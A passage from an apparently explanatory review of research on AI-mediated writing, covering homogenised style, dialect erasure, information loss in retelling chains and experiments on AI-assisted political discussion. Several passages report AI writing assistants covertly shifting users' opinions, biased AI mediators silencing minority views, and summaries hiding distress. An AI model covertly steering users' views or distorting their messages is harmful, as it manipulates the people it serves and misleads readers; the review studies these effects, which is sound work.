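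Readers' prejudice could undo this. When 80 of every 100 posts are polished, readers may start to assume that unpolished ones are careless or cranky and give them less attention. If that lowers the value of an unaided post by 5, a minority speaker would spend 6 to get 5. Posting through the AI would still mean spending 4 to get 2. Minority speakers would therefore stop posting, and the speakers' total would drop to 480, as it did when the AI was compulsory. If prejudice lowered the value by only 3, minority speakers would each gain 1 by posting unaided, and the total would be 500.

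The prejudice may also grow as unaided posts get rarer, which would produce a spiral. Suppose an unaided post loses 4 times the share of all posts that are polished. Suppose too that the 20 minority speakers' gains before this loss differ slightly, so that five people gain 3, five gain 3.3, five gain 3.5 and five gain 3.7. At first 80% of posts are polished and the loss is 3.2, so only the five people at 3 stop. Polished posts then make up 84% of the total, the loss rises to 3.4, and the five at 3.3 stop as well. The remaining ten stop over the next two rounds. If the loss had stayed at 3.2, 15 of the 20 would have kept posting.

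Unlike Noelle-Neumann's spiral, which works through the opinions people seem to hold, this one works through how their posts are written, so it can silence the minority even if no reader disagrees with them. The minority could escape the spiral if the AI learned to express unusual views without blurring them, or if readers could easily tell a carefully written but unpolished post from a careless one.

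### How AI can bring people back

Filtering can also lead silent people to speak again. If abusive replies lowered each minority speaker's payoff on the forum by a further 5, speaking would leave them 1 worse off, and they would stay silent even without AI. If a filter removed the abuse, all 20 would speak again and each would gain 4. The abusers would be no worse off than in the no-AI benchmark, where they would have had nobody to abuse.

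Such a filter must not mistakenly remove too many of the minority's own posts. If it removes a share q of them at random, each post is worth 10(1 − q) on average to its author but still takes effort worth 6, so the minority stops posting again once q is above 40%.

Bao and Liu's model is also more favourable to filtering if the filter removes hostile replies as well as toxic posts. They note that removing these replies would be like making authors less averse to dislikes. If it halved the harm from each dislike, the average reaction to a civil minority post in the 80–20 example would rise from −0.15 to 0.075, so reaching more readers would encourage the minority to post. Even a filter that removes only toxic posts encourages both sides to post if readers care little enough about which side an author is on.

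Readers can also filter posts for themselves. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a browser extension that rewrites the harmful parts of a post while trying to preserve the post's meaning. Only the person who installs it sees the rewritten version. In two user studies, people valued being able to stay in communities they would otherwise avoid.

In Sarkar and Hadfield's model, forceful language from the other side helps keep moderates quiet, so softening posts could lead them to speak again. But softening posts would also weaken the encouragement that people get from forceful language on their own side, so the net effect could go either way.

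A calmer discussion also does not necessarily attract more people. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), AI-written continuations of human discussions were more positive and less toxic than the originals, but no people took part in them, so the study could not measure whether people would join or leave. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found in two experiments that summaries improved the quality of comments but people engaged less.

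AI can help more directly by making it easier to speak. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that it could coach people to put their views into words before a group meets, which would help those less skilled at arguing. The paper also warns that an AI mediator could end up "unfairly silencing minority viewpoints". The effects differ partly because participants can reject a coach's wording but may be unable to change a mediator's account of what the group thinks.

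An AI can also speak in someone's place. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) explores this in face-to-face discussions, where a person may not want to raise a socially risky point themselves. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an AI that paraphrases a dissenting member's message and posts the paraphrase as its own. An anonymous message, by contrast, would reveal that someone in the group disagrees, and a powerful member might try to work out who.

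This protects the dissenter, but the silence game suggests a drawback. People in the game speak up when they can see that others agree with them. If the AI seems to be the only one who disagrees, the group hears the argument, but other dissenters do not learn that they have an ally.

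## Tests of what language models change when they rewrite a text

The forum example assumed that an AI blurs unusual views by a certain amount. To find out what real models change, researchers ask a model to rewrite texts that people wrote, then compare the rewrites with the originals. They mostly choose texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI is unlikely to have helped write them.

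Tests of the same rewrite can give different but correct results, depending partly on what they measure. For the chatbot's rewrite of the tenant's complaint about the heating, a count of shared words would show a large change, and so would a measure of how angry the tenant sounds. A measure of topic would show almost no change, since both versions are about a cold flat.

A test also needs a standard of comparison, because people who ask for edits want something changed. Comparing the rewrite with the original shows how much the model changed, including what the writer would have changed anyway. A test can measure that part by also comparing the rewrite with the writer's own revision.

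### Essays revised by students and by AI

Abdulhai and colleagues could compare language models' revisions with both the original drafts and the writers' own revisions. In 2021, 86 university students drafted essays on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers later gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They asked each model for a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections only, a completed essay or an expanded one.

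They compared meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Each essay becomes a point in space, and revising the essay moves the point. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays much further, mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no student's essay. Completing and expanding the essays moved them furthest, but minimal and grammar-only edits also moved them a long way.

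The edits also made the essays less personal. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives, while the students typically changed the frequency of each type of word by less than 5%. When asked for minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31–56%. General revisions also contained 37–54% more positive emotional words and 24–38% more negative ones.

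The evidence that edits reversed students' arguments is weaker, because it rests mainly on examples. In one, the grammar edit by Claude Haiku swapped the benefits and drawbacks of self-driving cars. The new sentence still concludes that America is not ready for them, so the edit made the sentence contradictory more than it reversed the student's position. Claude also had the expert's comments, which may have called for more than grammar corrections. But the comments can't explain the whole pattern, since the models changed the essays' emotional tone even more when they didn't have them.

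The test also treats every edit as final, whereas students can reject edits, especially in a program that shows each change separately.

### When people choose how much to hand over

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a study in which people could decide what to accept from the AI. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked.

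About half of the participants with access to AI used it lightly, for example to look things up or get advice, and had it write less than 40% of the text. Their essays resembled the unaided ones. The other half relied on it heavily, and the share of their essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. This increase is relative, so if 30 of every 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 of every 100 heavily assisted ones would be.

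Participants were randomly assigned access to the AI, but they chose whether to rely on it. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let the AI write, so some of the neutral essays may express what their writers thought. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which side each essay took.

Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote alone and reported struggling about as much, so it is hard to say they were worse off. Readers who wanted to know what the writers thought may have lost more.

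### Peer reviews written by AI

Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. A detection program classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated, even though the conference prohibited such reviews and reviewers' professional reputations were at stake, since senior researchers could see who had written each one.

The researchers compared two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers, one that the detector attributed to a person and one to AI. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones. The study's abstract describes this difference as a full point, but it is 0.3. AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results and 84% more likely to comment on whether the method would work at a larger scale. Human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity.

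Both reviews covered the same paper, so differences in paper quality can't explain the higher scores. But reviewers who hand their work to AI may be more lenient or more rushed than others, so their reviews might have differed even without it. The effect on any one paper is also small. If one of a paper's four reviewers uses AI, a gap of 0.3 raises the average score by less than 0.1. The change in criteria may matter more, because researchers learn from reviews what to work on.

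### Less variety in style

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured homogenisation in more than 880,000 texts from seven collections. In one experiment, they asked GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B to rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science paper abstracts. They scored each text's complexity by averaging five measures, such as the share of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean).

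Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting reduced this variance by 21–50%. They report the following changes for two of the instructions, one to rephrase the text and one to improve its syntax and grammar.

| Model | Stories, rephrased | Stories, grammar | Abstracts, rephrased | Abstracts, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −16% | −24% | −21% | −18% |
| GPT-3.5 | −31% | −25% | −22% | −21% |
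| Llama 3 70B | −50% | −24% | −29% | +23% |

The 16% fall and the 23% rise could be due to chance, but the other changes are unlikely to be. Variance makes the changes look larger than they would to a reader, because it squares each text's distance from the average. A 21% fall in variance means texts were typically about 11% closer to the average, and a 50% fall means they were about 29% closer.

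Variety also declined in texts that people published. Sourati and colleagues tracked 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch and 80,238 paper abstracts month by month from 2018. In all three, the trend in variance turned more sharply downward after ChatGPT's release. The variance of abstracts was already falling, but then fell almost three times as fast. Only the news articles showed an immediate drop.

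Many things changed after November 2022, so the researchers also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict the later variance. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories, but not clearly for news. The Reddit result is less reliable than the one for abstracts because the test estimated 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. Even a good prediction doesn't prove that AI was the cause. For example, new kinds of writers could have joined a site as AI spread and changed its range of styles.

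### Weaker clues about the author

Readers may learn less about a writer from a more uniform style. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess writers' traits from speeches in the US Congress, student essays, reactions to news stories and Facebook posts. They then ran the same programs on AI rewrites. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of each group's members that a program identifies with the share of its guesses that are correct.

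| Trait | Random guessing | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Share of the advantage over guessing that was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

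The programs were not much better than guessing to begin with, so the average fall of about 6 points is substantial. For most traits, rewriting removed between a third and a half of their advantage over guessing.

In rewritten texts, the programs also too often classified authors as male or Democratic, and as older or less empathetic than they were. Relying on such cues would mislead a reader about some groups more than others.

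Some of the clues that Sourati and colleagues describe as erased had only become slightly weaker. For example, people who valued loyalty used more words about friends, with a correlation of 0.075 in the originals and 0.060 in the rewrites. The second correlation was no longer statistically significant, but it is nearly the same as the first. Other clues survived intact, such as the link between neuroticism and negative emotion words.

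Losing these clues can also benefit writers. Sourati and colleagues note that the clues can help a clinician detect illness, but can also help someone spy on people and discriminate against them. A job applicant, for example, may be glad that a recruiter can no longer guess their age.

### Did the meaning survive?

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserved the core content, and Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) repeats that the overall meaning did not change. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models consistently alter the intended meaning. The two teams studied different texts and measured different things, so they could both be right.

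Sourati and colleagues measured the similarity between the embeddings of each original text and its rewrite, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. The similarity was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts and rated them an average of 2.97 out of 3 for conveying the same information.

Rewrites can all shift in the same direction even if each stays very similar to its original. A similarity score of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between an essay and its rewrite. If a model turned every essay by 18 degrees towards the same point, each rewrite would still score 0.95. Sourati and colleagues measured how far each text moved, while Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at the direction and at how far the students moved their own essays.

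The kind of text also matters. A story about someone tied to a chair doesn't argue for a side, so a model can change many words without changing an argument. An essay for self-driving cars and one against them share most of their subject matter and may differ only by a "not". Abdulhai and colleagues also gave their models expert comments that invited changes in content, whereas Sourati and colleagues used shorter, neutral instructions.

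### Can readers adjust to polished messages?

A program trained on ordinary writing might misjudge polished text only because its training included too little of it. If so, readers could learn to compensate, as people learn that a reserved colleague who says "slightly disappointed" is furious. To test this, Chen and Chen trained new programs on polished messages.

The researchers gave four small open models the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." They then used programs to estimate qualities such as hostility and politeness in the original and polished messages, and compared the estimates with people's ratings of the originals. For toxicity, the correlation was 0.830 on the original messages and 0.345 after Llama-3.1-8B polished them, so the polished messages retained 42% of the signal. They retained 67% for politeness, 93% for the intensity of emotions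 and 98% for topic, so measuring topic alone would have missed almost all of the loss.

Training on polished text raised the correlation for toxicity from 0.345 to 0.533, recovering 39% of the loss. The rest seems to be lost because the model had turned messages of different hostility into nearly the same text. Another AI reader recovered only 6% of its own loss when told that the messages were polished and asked to judge the original writer. People might do better than either program, especially if they know the sender.

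Rewording alone doesn't explain the loss. When Chen and Chen translated the messages into German and back, about 21% of the text changed, but the messages retained 89–100% of each social signal. Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% of the text and removed the features that convey hostility. It removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, changed only 10% of the text and retained at least 94% of each signal.

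A polisher works only from the message, so its output is a garbling, which can help only readers who don't make full use of the original. The retrained program detected irony slightly better in polished posts than the first program had in the originals, but Chen and Chen trained each program only once, so this may be partly luck.

The loss is uneven when only some people polish their messages. Chen and Chen simulated a case where half the senders polish with Llama-3.1-8B and a reader tries to find the most hostile tenth of all senders. The reader finds 73% of the hostile senders who wrote unaided but 6% of those who polished. As with the "drunk moron" comment, this hinders moderators but spares other readers some abuse.

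Asking a model to preserve the writer's tone does not reliably work. One of the models followed this instruction, mostly by leaving the message unchanged, and another did not.

### When AI systems retell a message many times

A message may pass through more than one AI. A tenant's chatbot might polish a complaint, the landlord's email program might summarise it, and another program might include the summary in a monthly report. Ghafouri and Ferrara studied such chains in *Lost Before Translation* (2026) with a version of the game of telephone. They had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on "the important parts" of a text 100 times in a row, seeing only the previous version each time, and ran each chain 100 times.

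The test tracked 26 facts and other details in a news article about a plan to renovate libraries. About nine survived on average, and most of the losses occurred in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but quotations and cautious phrases such as "likely to increase" usually disappeared within one to three steps. These early losses matter most because real chains are rarely 100 steps long. The instruction to pass on the important parts also encouraged shortening, and the article shrank from 195 words to about 50.

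Rewriting also made the texts more alike in how confident they sounded. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from very hesitant to absolutely certain, spanning 4.8 points on a 10-point scale. By the end of the rewriting, they spanned only 0.6 points, because the hesitant texts had become more confident and the certain ones less so. When a text presented three views on data privacy, fewer than one remained on average.

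When a text contained both strong and weak arguments, the models kept the strong ones more often. They kept arguments for and against a policy about equally often, whereas in the 13-topic rewriting test, the models shifted posts in a common direction.

The most abrupt change came in the last step, when Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to share the text with a human reader. After the 100 steps before it, 96% of the posts that expressed anxiety about a new job still did so, and 94% of the angry posts were still angry. After the last step, those shares were 27% and 59%, and most of the posts that changed had become hopeful. A polite final summary could therefore hide a tenant's distress even if every earlier program had preserved it.

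Other retelling tests show that the outcome depends on the task. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that an earlier version of ChatGPT favoured negative and threatening content, as people do. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues found that distortion accumulated over chains of translations, faster or slower depending on the languages, and that better instructions reduced the distortion.

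Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people for each of their tests and gave them either the original text or the version from the end of the chain. Those who read the original article about the libraries answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the retold version. Readers of the retold version found it less informative, but they supported the project about as much as readers of the original did.

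Readers nevertheless found the retold texts about sweeteners more credible, by 0.6 points out of 7 for a hesitant original and 0.9 for an overconfident one. The increase may be justified for the overconfident text, because the retelling toned down claims it had presented as mathematical fact. It is more worrying for the hesitant text if its author had good reason to hesitate. A reader who sees only the final version can't tell whether the original was hesitant or overconfident.

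### Dialects and second-language writing

Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English have their own conventions, which an AI may treat as mistakes. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which models turned "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" into "Please complete the task & respond promptly". The rewrite keeps the request but drops "kindly", which in Indian English also conveys respect for someone of higher rank.

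They listed 108 such expressions and had five small open models rewrite texts that contained them. When asked for more professional and grammatical text, the models removed 53% of the expressions, including 72% of those that expressed politeness or a social relationship but only 37% of distinctive vocabulary. The paper's headline figure is only about 10%, apparently because that average includes many texts with none of the expressions.

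Asking the models to preserve regional expressions reduced the average loss by 29%. But in one model's output, it also made expressions more likely to survive without their original social meaning. Navneet and colleagues judged this using programs and their own inspection and did not ask speakers of these dialects, so it is unclear how much the speakers would mind.

A similar bias affects African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models and found that all of them favoured Standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English. The texts came from Twitter, so the result may not apply to formal writing. Adjusting the models' internal activity reduced the bias more than changing their instructions did.

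AI may also misunderstand dialects when it reads them. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes tests in which widely used models gave worse answers to questions in African American English than to equivalent questions in standard English. A summariser with the same weakness could misreport a tenant's complaint written in that dialect, even if the tenant had never used AI.

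Some writers will welcome the edits. A person who asks for "professional" English may want to sound like the employer, and someone writing in a second language may be glad to lose what they regard as errors. These tests start from an existing message, so they don't measure the benefit to people who would send nothing without AI. The user study by Abdulhai and colleagues can't show this benefit for second-language writers either, because it included only native speakers.

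People who want to keep their dialect have fewer options. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), linguists report that models asked for academic text in Nigerian or Jamaican English produce an exaggerated style full of Nigerian Pidgin or Jamaican Creole. Even when asked for British English, the models could not maintain British spelling for more than a few paragraphs. A Nigerian academic who wants help with grammar but not a change of dialect may have to undo many of the edits by hand.

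## Experiments with people who write and talk through AI

Tests that compare a model's rewrite with the original usually treat the rewrite as the final text. But writers can ignore or edit a suggestion, and readers may react in ways that no measure of wording would predict. Experiments with people can capture both the writers' and the readers' responses. If researchers randomly choose which participants get an AI tool, the others provide a no-AI benchmark.

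### Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through a website for paid studies and asked them to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. 65 participants, chosen at random, got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. When they paused, up to ten words appeared in grey, and they could press a key to accept them or keep typing.

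The writers accepted one in eight suggestions, or almost six per text. Since a text needed only 50 words, AI supplied around half of what they wrote.

| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Share of the text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans gained more efficiency from the AI, but the time savings don't support this. Both groups saved about a third of their time, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. They base the conclusion on writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Writing speed includes the words people typed themselves, so the result tends to be lower for anyone who accepts more suggestions. For example, if two people both write 24 words a minute, the one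 who accepts four suggestions scores 6 and the one who accepts six scores 4.

The evidence that Indian writers had to edit suggestions more often is also weak. They did so in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. The researchers tested this difference on 100 random resamples of their data, a method that can make even a tiny difference look significant. The resamples varied enough that the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

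The evidence of homogenisation is stronger. The average similarity between the embeddings of an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. A randomly chosen AI-assisted pair of texts would be more similar than a randomly chosen unaided pair about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests, because each text appears in dozens of pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

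The AI also made people's texts about 0.3 standard deviations more similar to those of others from their own country. Agarwal and colleagues then compared AI-assisted texts from each country with unaided texts from the other. AI brought Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and Americans' writing 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. This would be expected if both groups were moving towards a shared AI style that is closer to how Americans already write.

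Some of the change was in subject matter, though most people kept their own favourites. The AI's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. No Indian writer chose sushi without AI, but three texts written with AI mentioned it. Indians chose Christmas at nearly the same rate with AI (5 of 36) as without it (3 of 24).

People who kept their own subject when writing with AI often described it differently. Indians writing unaided about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Those using AI wrote more about family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Their descriptions of biryani mentioned "rich flavors" instead of regional recipes and side dishes. These examples come from the researchers' reading of the texts.

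The leave emails contained few such references, so they are a better test of style. A program could tell Indian from American authors 83% of the time when they wrote unaided, but only 60% when they had AI. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 55% of the time. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the drop, because AI did not reduce errors more for Indians than for Americans.

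A boss reading one of these emails would learn less about where the sender came from, which might protect the sender from prejudice. It is harder to tell whether the writers lost anything they valued, because the study didn't measure their satisfaction or readers' reactions.

Other experiments have found homogenisation. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) offered some short-story writers ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer's 2026 meta-analysis of 19 studies found that AI had a small but statistically significant homogenising effect.

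The size of the effect on similarity does not by itself determine the effect on welfare. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, the same loss of variety can accompany a gain or a loss in welfare, depending on how much people value standing out. In the story experiment, a reader who judges one story at a time benefits from the AI, and only someone who reads many would notice that they are alike.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

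Castro and colleagues' model assumes that an AI changes what people write but not what they want to say. Several experiments suggest that it can change both. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a GPT-3 writing assistant set up to argue for one side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), the assistant made people twice as likely to write a post agreeing with it. Their answers to a later survey also moved toward the assistant's position.

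Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, with Jakesch and four other colleagues, published two further experiments in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided. Another got suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour testing. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, to check whether the arguments alone would have the same effect.

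People who wrote with the AI ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided, a difference of about an eighth of the scale's range. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the shift did not come only from learning new facts about testing, which might have left people better informed.

About 30% of the people with the AI accepted none of its suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. Because people chose whether to accept suggestions, this group may have differed from the others to begin with. But if people who disliked tests were more likely to reject the suggestions, the group's shift would have looked smaller than it was.

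The second experiment accounted for starting opinions by asking 1,097 people for their views weeks before the writing task. They then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The opinions of people who wrote with the AI moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote without it did not change.

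Most participants thought the AI was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the effect. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped." A label that describes an assistant as biased may therefore do little to help even the users who read it.

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, because a mismatch feels uncomfortable. They may infer their opinions from their own essay, as an outsider would. Or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily when they take the survey afterward. The third effect might fade within hours, and the experiments did not measure how long the shift lasted.

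The bias in these experiments was also deliberate. In the 13-topic rewriting test, models tilted posts without being told to, but this does not show that an ordinary assistant would shift a writer's opinion by half a point. If it changed writers' minds at all, the tilt could also spread through the writers' own opinions. The network model leaves this out, because opinions in it change only through what people read.

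Welfare is also harder to measure when using AI changes the writer's opinion. Someone who opposed standardised tests before using the AI might be unhappy with an essay that half supports them, but may be content with it afterwards. The essay's value to its writer then depends on whether one uses the old opinion or the new one. The same problem arises with Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that heavy users of AI wrote more neutral essays but were about as satisfied as other writers.

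### Rephrasing arguments about guns

AI can change people's wording without influencing their opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to make political arguments less hostile without changing anyone's position. Their experiment is among the clearest evidence that AI mediation can benefit someone other than its user.

In October 2022, researchers paired 1,574 Americans online with people who disagreed with them about gun laws. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an AI assistant. Before that person's first message of more than four words was sent, and at every second turn after that, the assistant offered three alternatives: one that restated the partner's point, one that acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate without agreeing with it (such as "I can see you care a lot about this issue"), and one that was simply more polite.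 The person could send any of these, edit one or send the original.

Argyle and colleagues report that people accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The messages they sent contained more positive emotion, hedging and signs of agreement than their drafts, but covered the same topics, such as background checks and school safety.

After the conversation, both people rated how heard, understood and respected they had felt. They also answered questions about their opponents in general, such as whether they respected the opinions of people who disagreed with them on guns. Argyle and colleagues call this outcome democratic reciprocity. In conversations that lasted long enough for at least one suggestion, the partners of people who had the assistant rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in pairs without AI. Their democratic reciprocity was 2.5 points higher, and about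 6 points higher in conversations that lasted long enough for all four planned suggestions.

People with the assistant did not report a better conversation themselves, though their respect for opponents rose nearly as much as their partners' did. Views on gun laws moved a little in all conversations, with no sign that the AI affected this.

The assistant therefore had a beneficial external effect. People might use it too little because most of the benefit goes to somebody else, whereas the tenants with dripping taps used a chatbot too much because the harm fell on their neighbours. If a platform left the assistant off by default, few people might turn it on, even if everyone would be better off in a forum where everyone used it.

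Part of the benefit may rest on a misunderstanding, because the partner feels understood when the sender may only have clicked on a sentence that GPT-3 wrote. In Gans's terms, the AI has made the message look as if more thought went into it. Senders also came to respect their opponents more, which suggests that the courtesy was at least partly sincere, but the experiment did not test how well the two people understood each other's views.

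The estimates also depend on who stayed in the conversation. Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the planned length. Argyle and colleagues compared chats of similar length with and without AI, a comparison that is valid only if the assistant did not affect who left early. They ran several checks that supported this assumption. If they are right, the assistant made conversations more pleasant without making people stay longer.

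When the researchers contacted participants again almost three months later, they found no evidence that the gains had persisted. This is common after a single brief conversation, and repeated use might have a greater effect.

No direct replication appears to have been published. The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm study uses AI for better political debates* describes a related study, which also found that a better tone and better arguments improved discussion without changing people's core political views, though participants became more open to other perspectives. This is consistent with the earlier result, but the study did not test the same tool.

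The original experiment took place a month before ChatGPT's release, when few people had reason to suspect that a polite stranger was using AI. Participants in a replication today would have more reason to suspect this. Also, only one person in each treated pair had the assistant. If both had it and knew that the other did, phrases like "I can see you care a lot" might soon sound formulaic.

### Four tools in small discussions

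A later experiment tested what happens when everyone in a conversation has AI. For *The impact of generative AI on social media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2026) recruited 680 people to match the US population and put them in groups of five on a site that resembled Reddit. Each group discussed each of three topics for ten minutes: whether cats or dogs are smarter, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. The researchers ran the sessions in January 2025 and randomly gave each group either no AI or one of four tools based on GPT-4o.

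The first tool was a chatbot beside the discussion. The second suggested ways to start a conversation, the third gave feedback on a draft, and the fourth offered ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral.

All four tools made comments longer. The average comment was 28.6 words in groups with the chatbot and 18.8 words in groups without AI. People with the chatbot or the ready-made replies also became more likely to think that AI would encourage them to join online discussions. Conversation starters spread participation more evenly within groups, which is some evidence that they helped quieter members.

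Readers were less impressed. People in groups with any of the tools gave more "dislike" reactions, and those in groups with the chatbot or the conversation starters found others' comments less informative and of lower quality. People also rated the replies they had received on a scale of 1 to 5. The figures below show how these ratings differed from those in groups without AI, after adjusting for factors such as age and political party.

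| Tool | Members who used it | Difference in ratings of replies | Members whom others suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 14% |
| Chatbot | 94% | −0.18 | 39% |
| Conversation starters | 72% | −0.29 | 38% |
| Feedback on drafts | 75% | −0.09 | 39% |
| Ready-made replies | 64% | +0.07 | 44% |

Møller and colleagues write that every tool except the ready-made replies significantly lowered these ratings. In the adjusted comparison, however, only the 0.29 drop for conversation starters is statistically significant at the 5% level. Even that result may be less certain than it looks, because the analysis appears to treat the five members of a group as independent although they took part in the same discussion.

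Comments that people wrote with the help of conversation starters had about 35% higher odds of getting a reply, but people in the groups that had this tool gave lower ratings to the replies they got. The comparison of odds was not randomized, because people chose when to use the tool, perhaps for the comments they cared about most. Still, a tool could produce more conversation that people enjoy less.

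Readers may have been dissatisfied partly because they suspected others of using AI (see the column on suspicion). Nobody told participants which comments had help from AI, but members of the treated groups had the tool themselves and could guess that others did too. Many described other people's comments as robotic or generic. The experiment can't separate the effect of worse comments from the effect of suspecting AI use. Even in the groups without AI, people suspected about one member in seven of using it.

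People using the ready-made replies chose an agreeing reply 49% of the time and a disagreeing one 21% of the time. On basic income, they chose an agreeing reply 51% of the time. This doesn't prove that the tool discouraged dissent, because people may agree about as often when they write for themselves. It does show that offering all sides equally is not enough to make people choose them equally often.

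Møller and colleagues also conclude that AI lowers the quality of later conversation even for people who don't use it. This would be an externality, which can reduce total welfare. But all five members of each treated group had the tool, so the non-users were people who had chosen not to use it. A cleaner test would give the tool to only two members of a group and compare the other three with people in groups without AI.

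The evidence of an effect on outsiders is stronger when the AI is a conversation partner instead of a mediator. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, people who had just dealt with an AI rated a caption by someone uninvolved in that exchange lower than people who had just dealt with a human did. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a second experiment gave similar results. It is an open question whether AI-polished messages from real people would have the same effect.

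Participants in Møller and colleagues' study mostly liked the tools as users, and on average they rated the idea of using them on real social media between 3.5 and 4 out of 5. Each person might therefore choose a tool that makes the discussion slightly worse for the other four. But the experiment did not compare the benefit to the user with the harm to the others, and the ready-made replies may not have done any harm.

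AI can also reduce how much people participate. In Heseltine and colleagues' experiments with simulated social media, AI summaries improved comments but reduced engagement. Toxicity and negative emotion did not systematically increase. The comments also became more similar in meaning to the summaries, so a tool for readers influenced what people wrote. A count of comments cannot show whether someone who read the summary and left only saved time or would have added a point that the summary missed.

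### When people know that AI is involved

Suspicion is hard to study in ordinary conversation because people can be right or wrong about who is using AI. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, removed this uncertainty by telling some people when ChatGPT was acting for the other person. Their 2,905 main participants played five games economists often use to study fairness, trust and cooperation. In each pair, ChatGPT could take over for one player, who still received the money, so anyone who treated the AI badly was hurting a real person.

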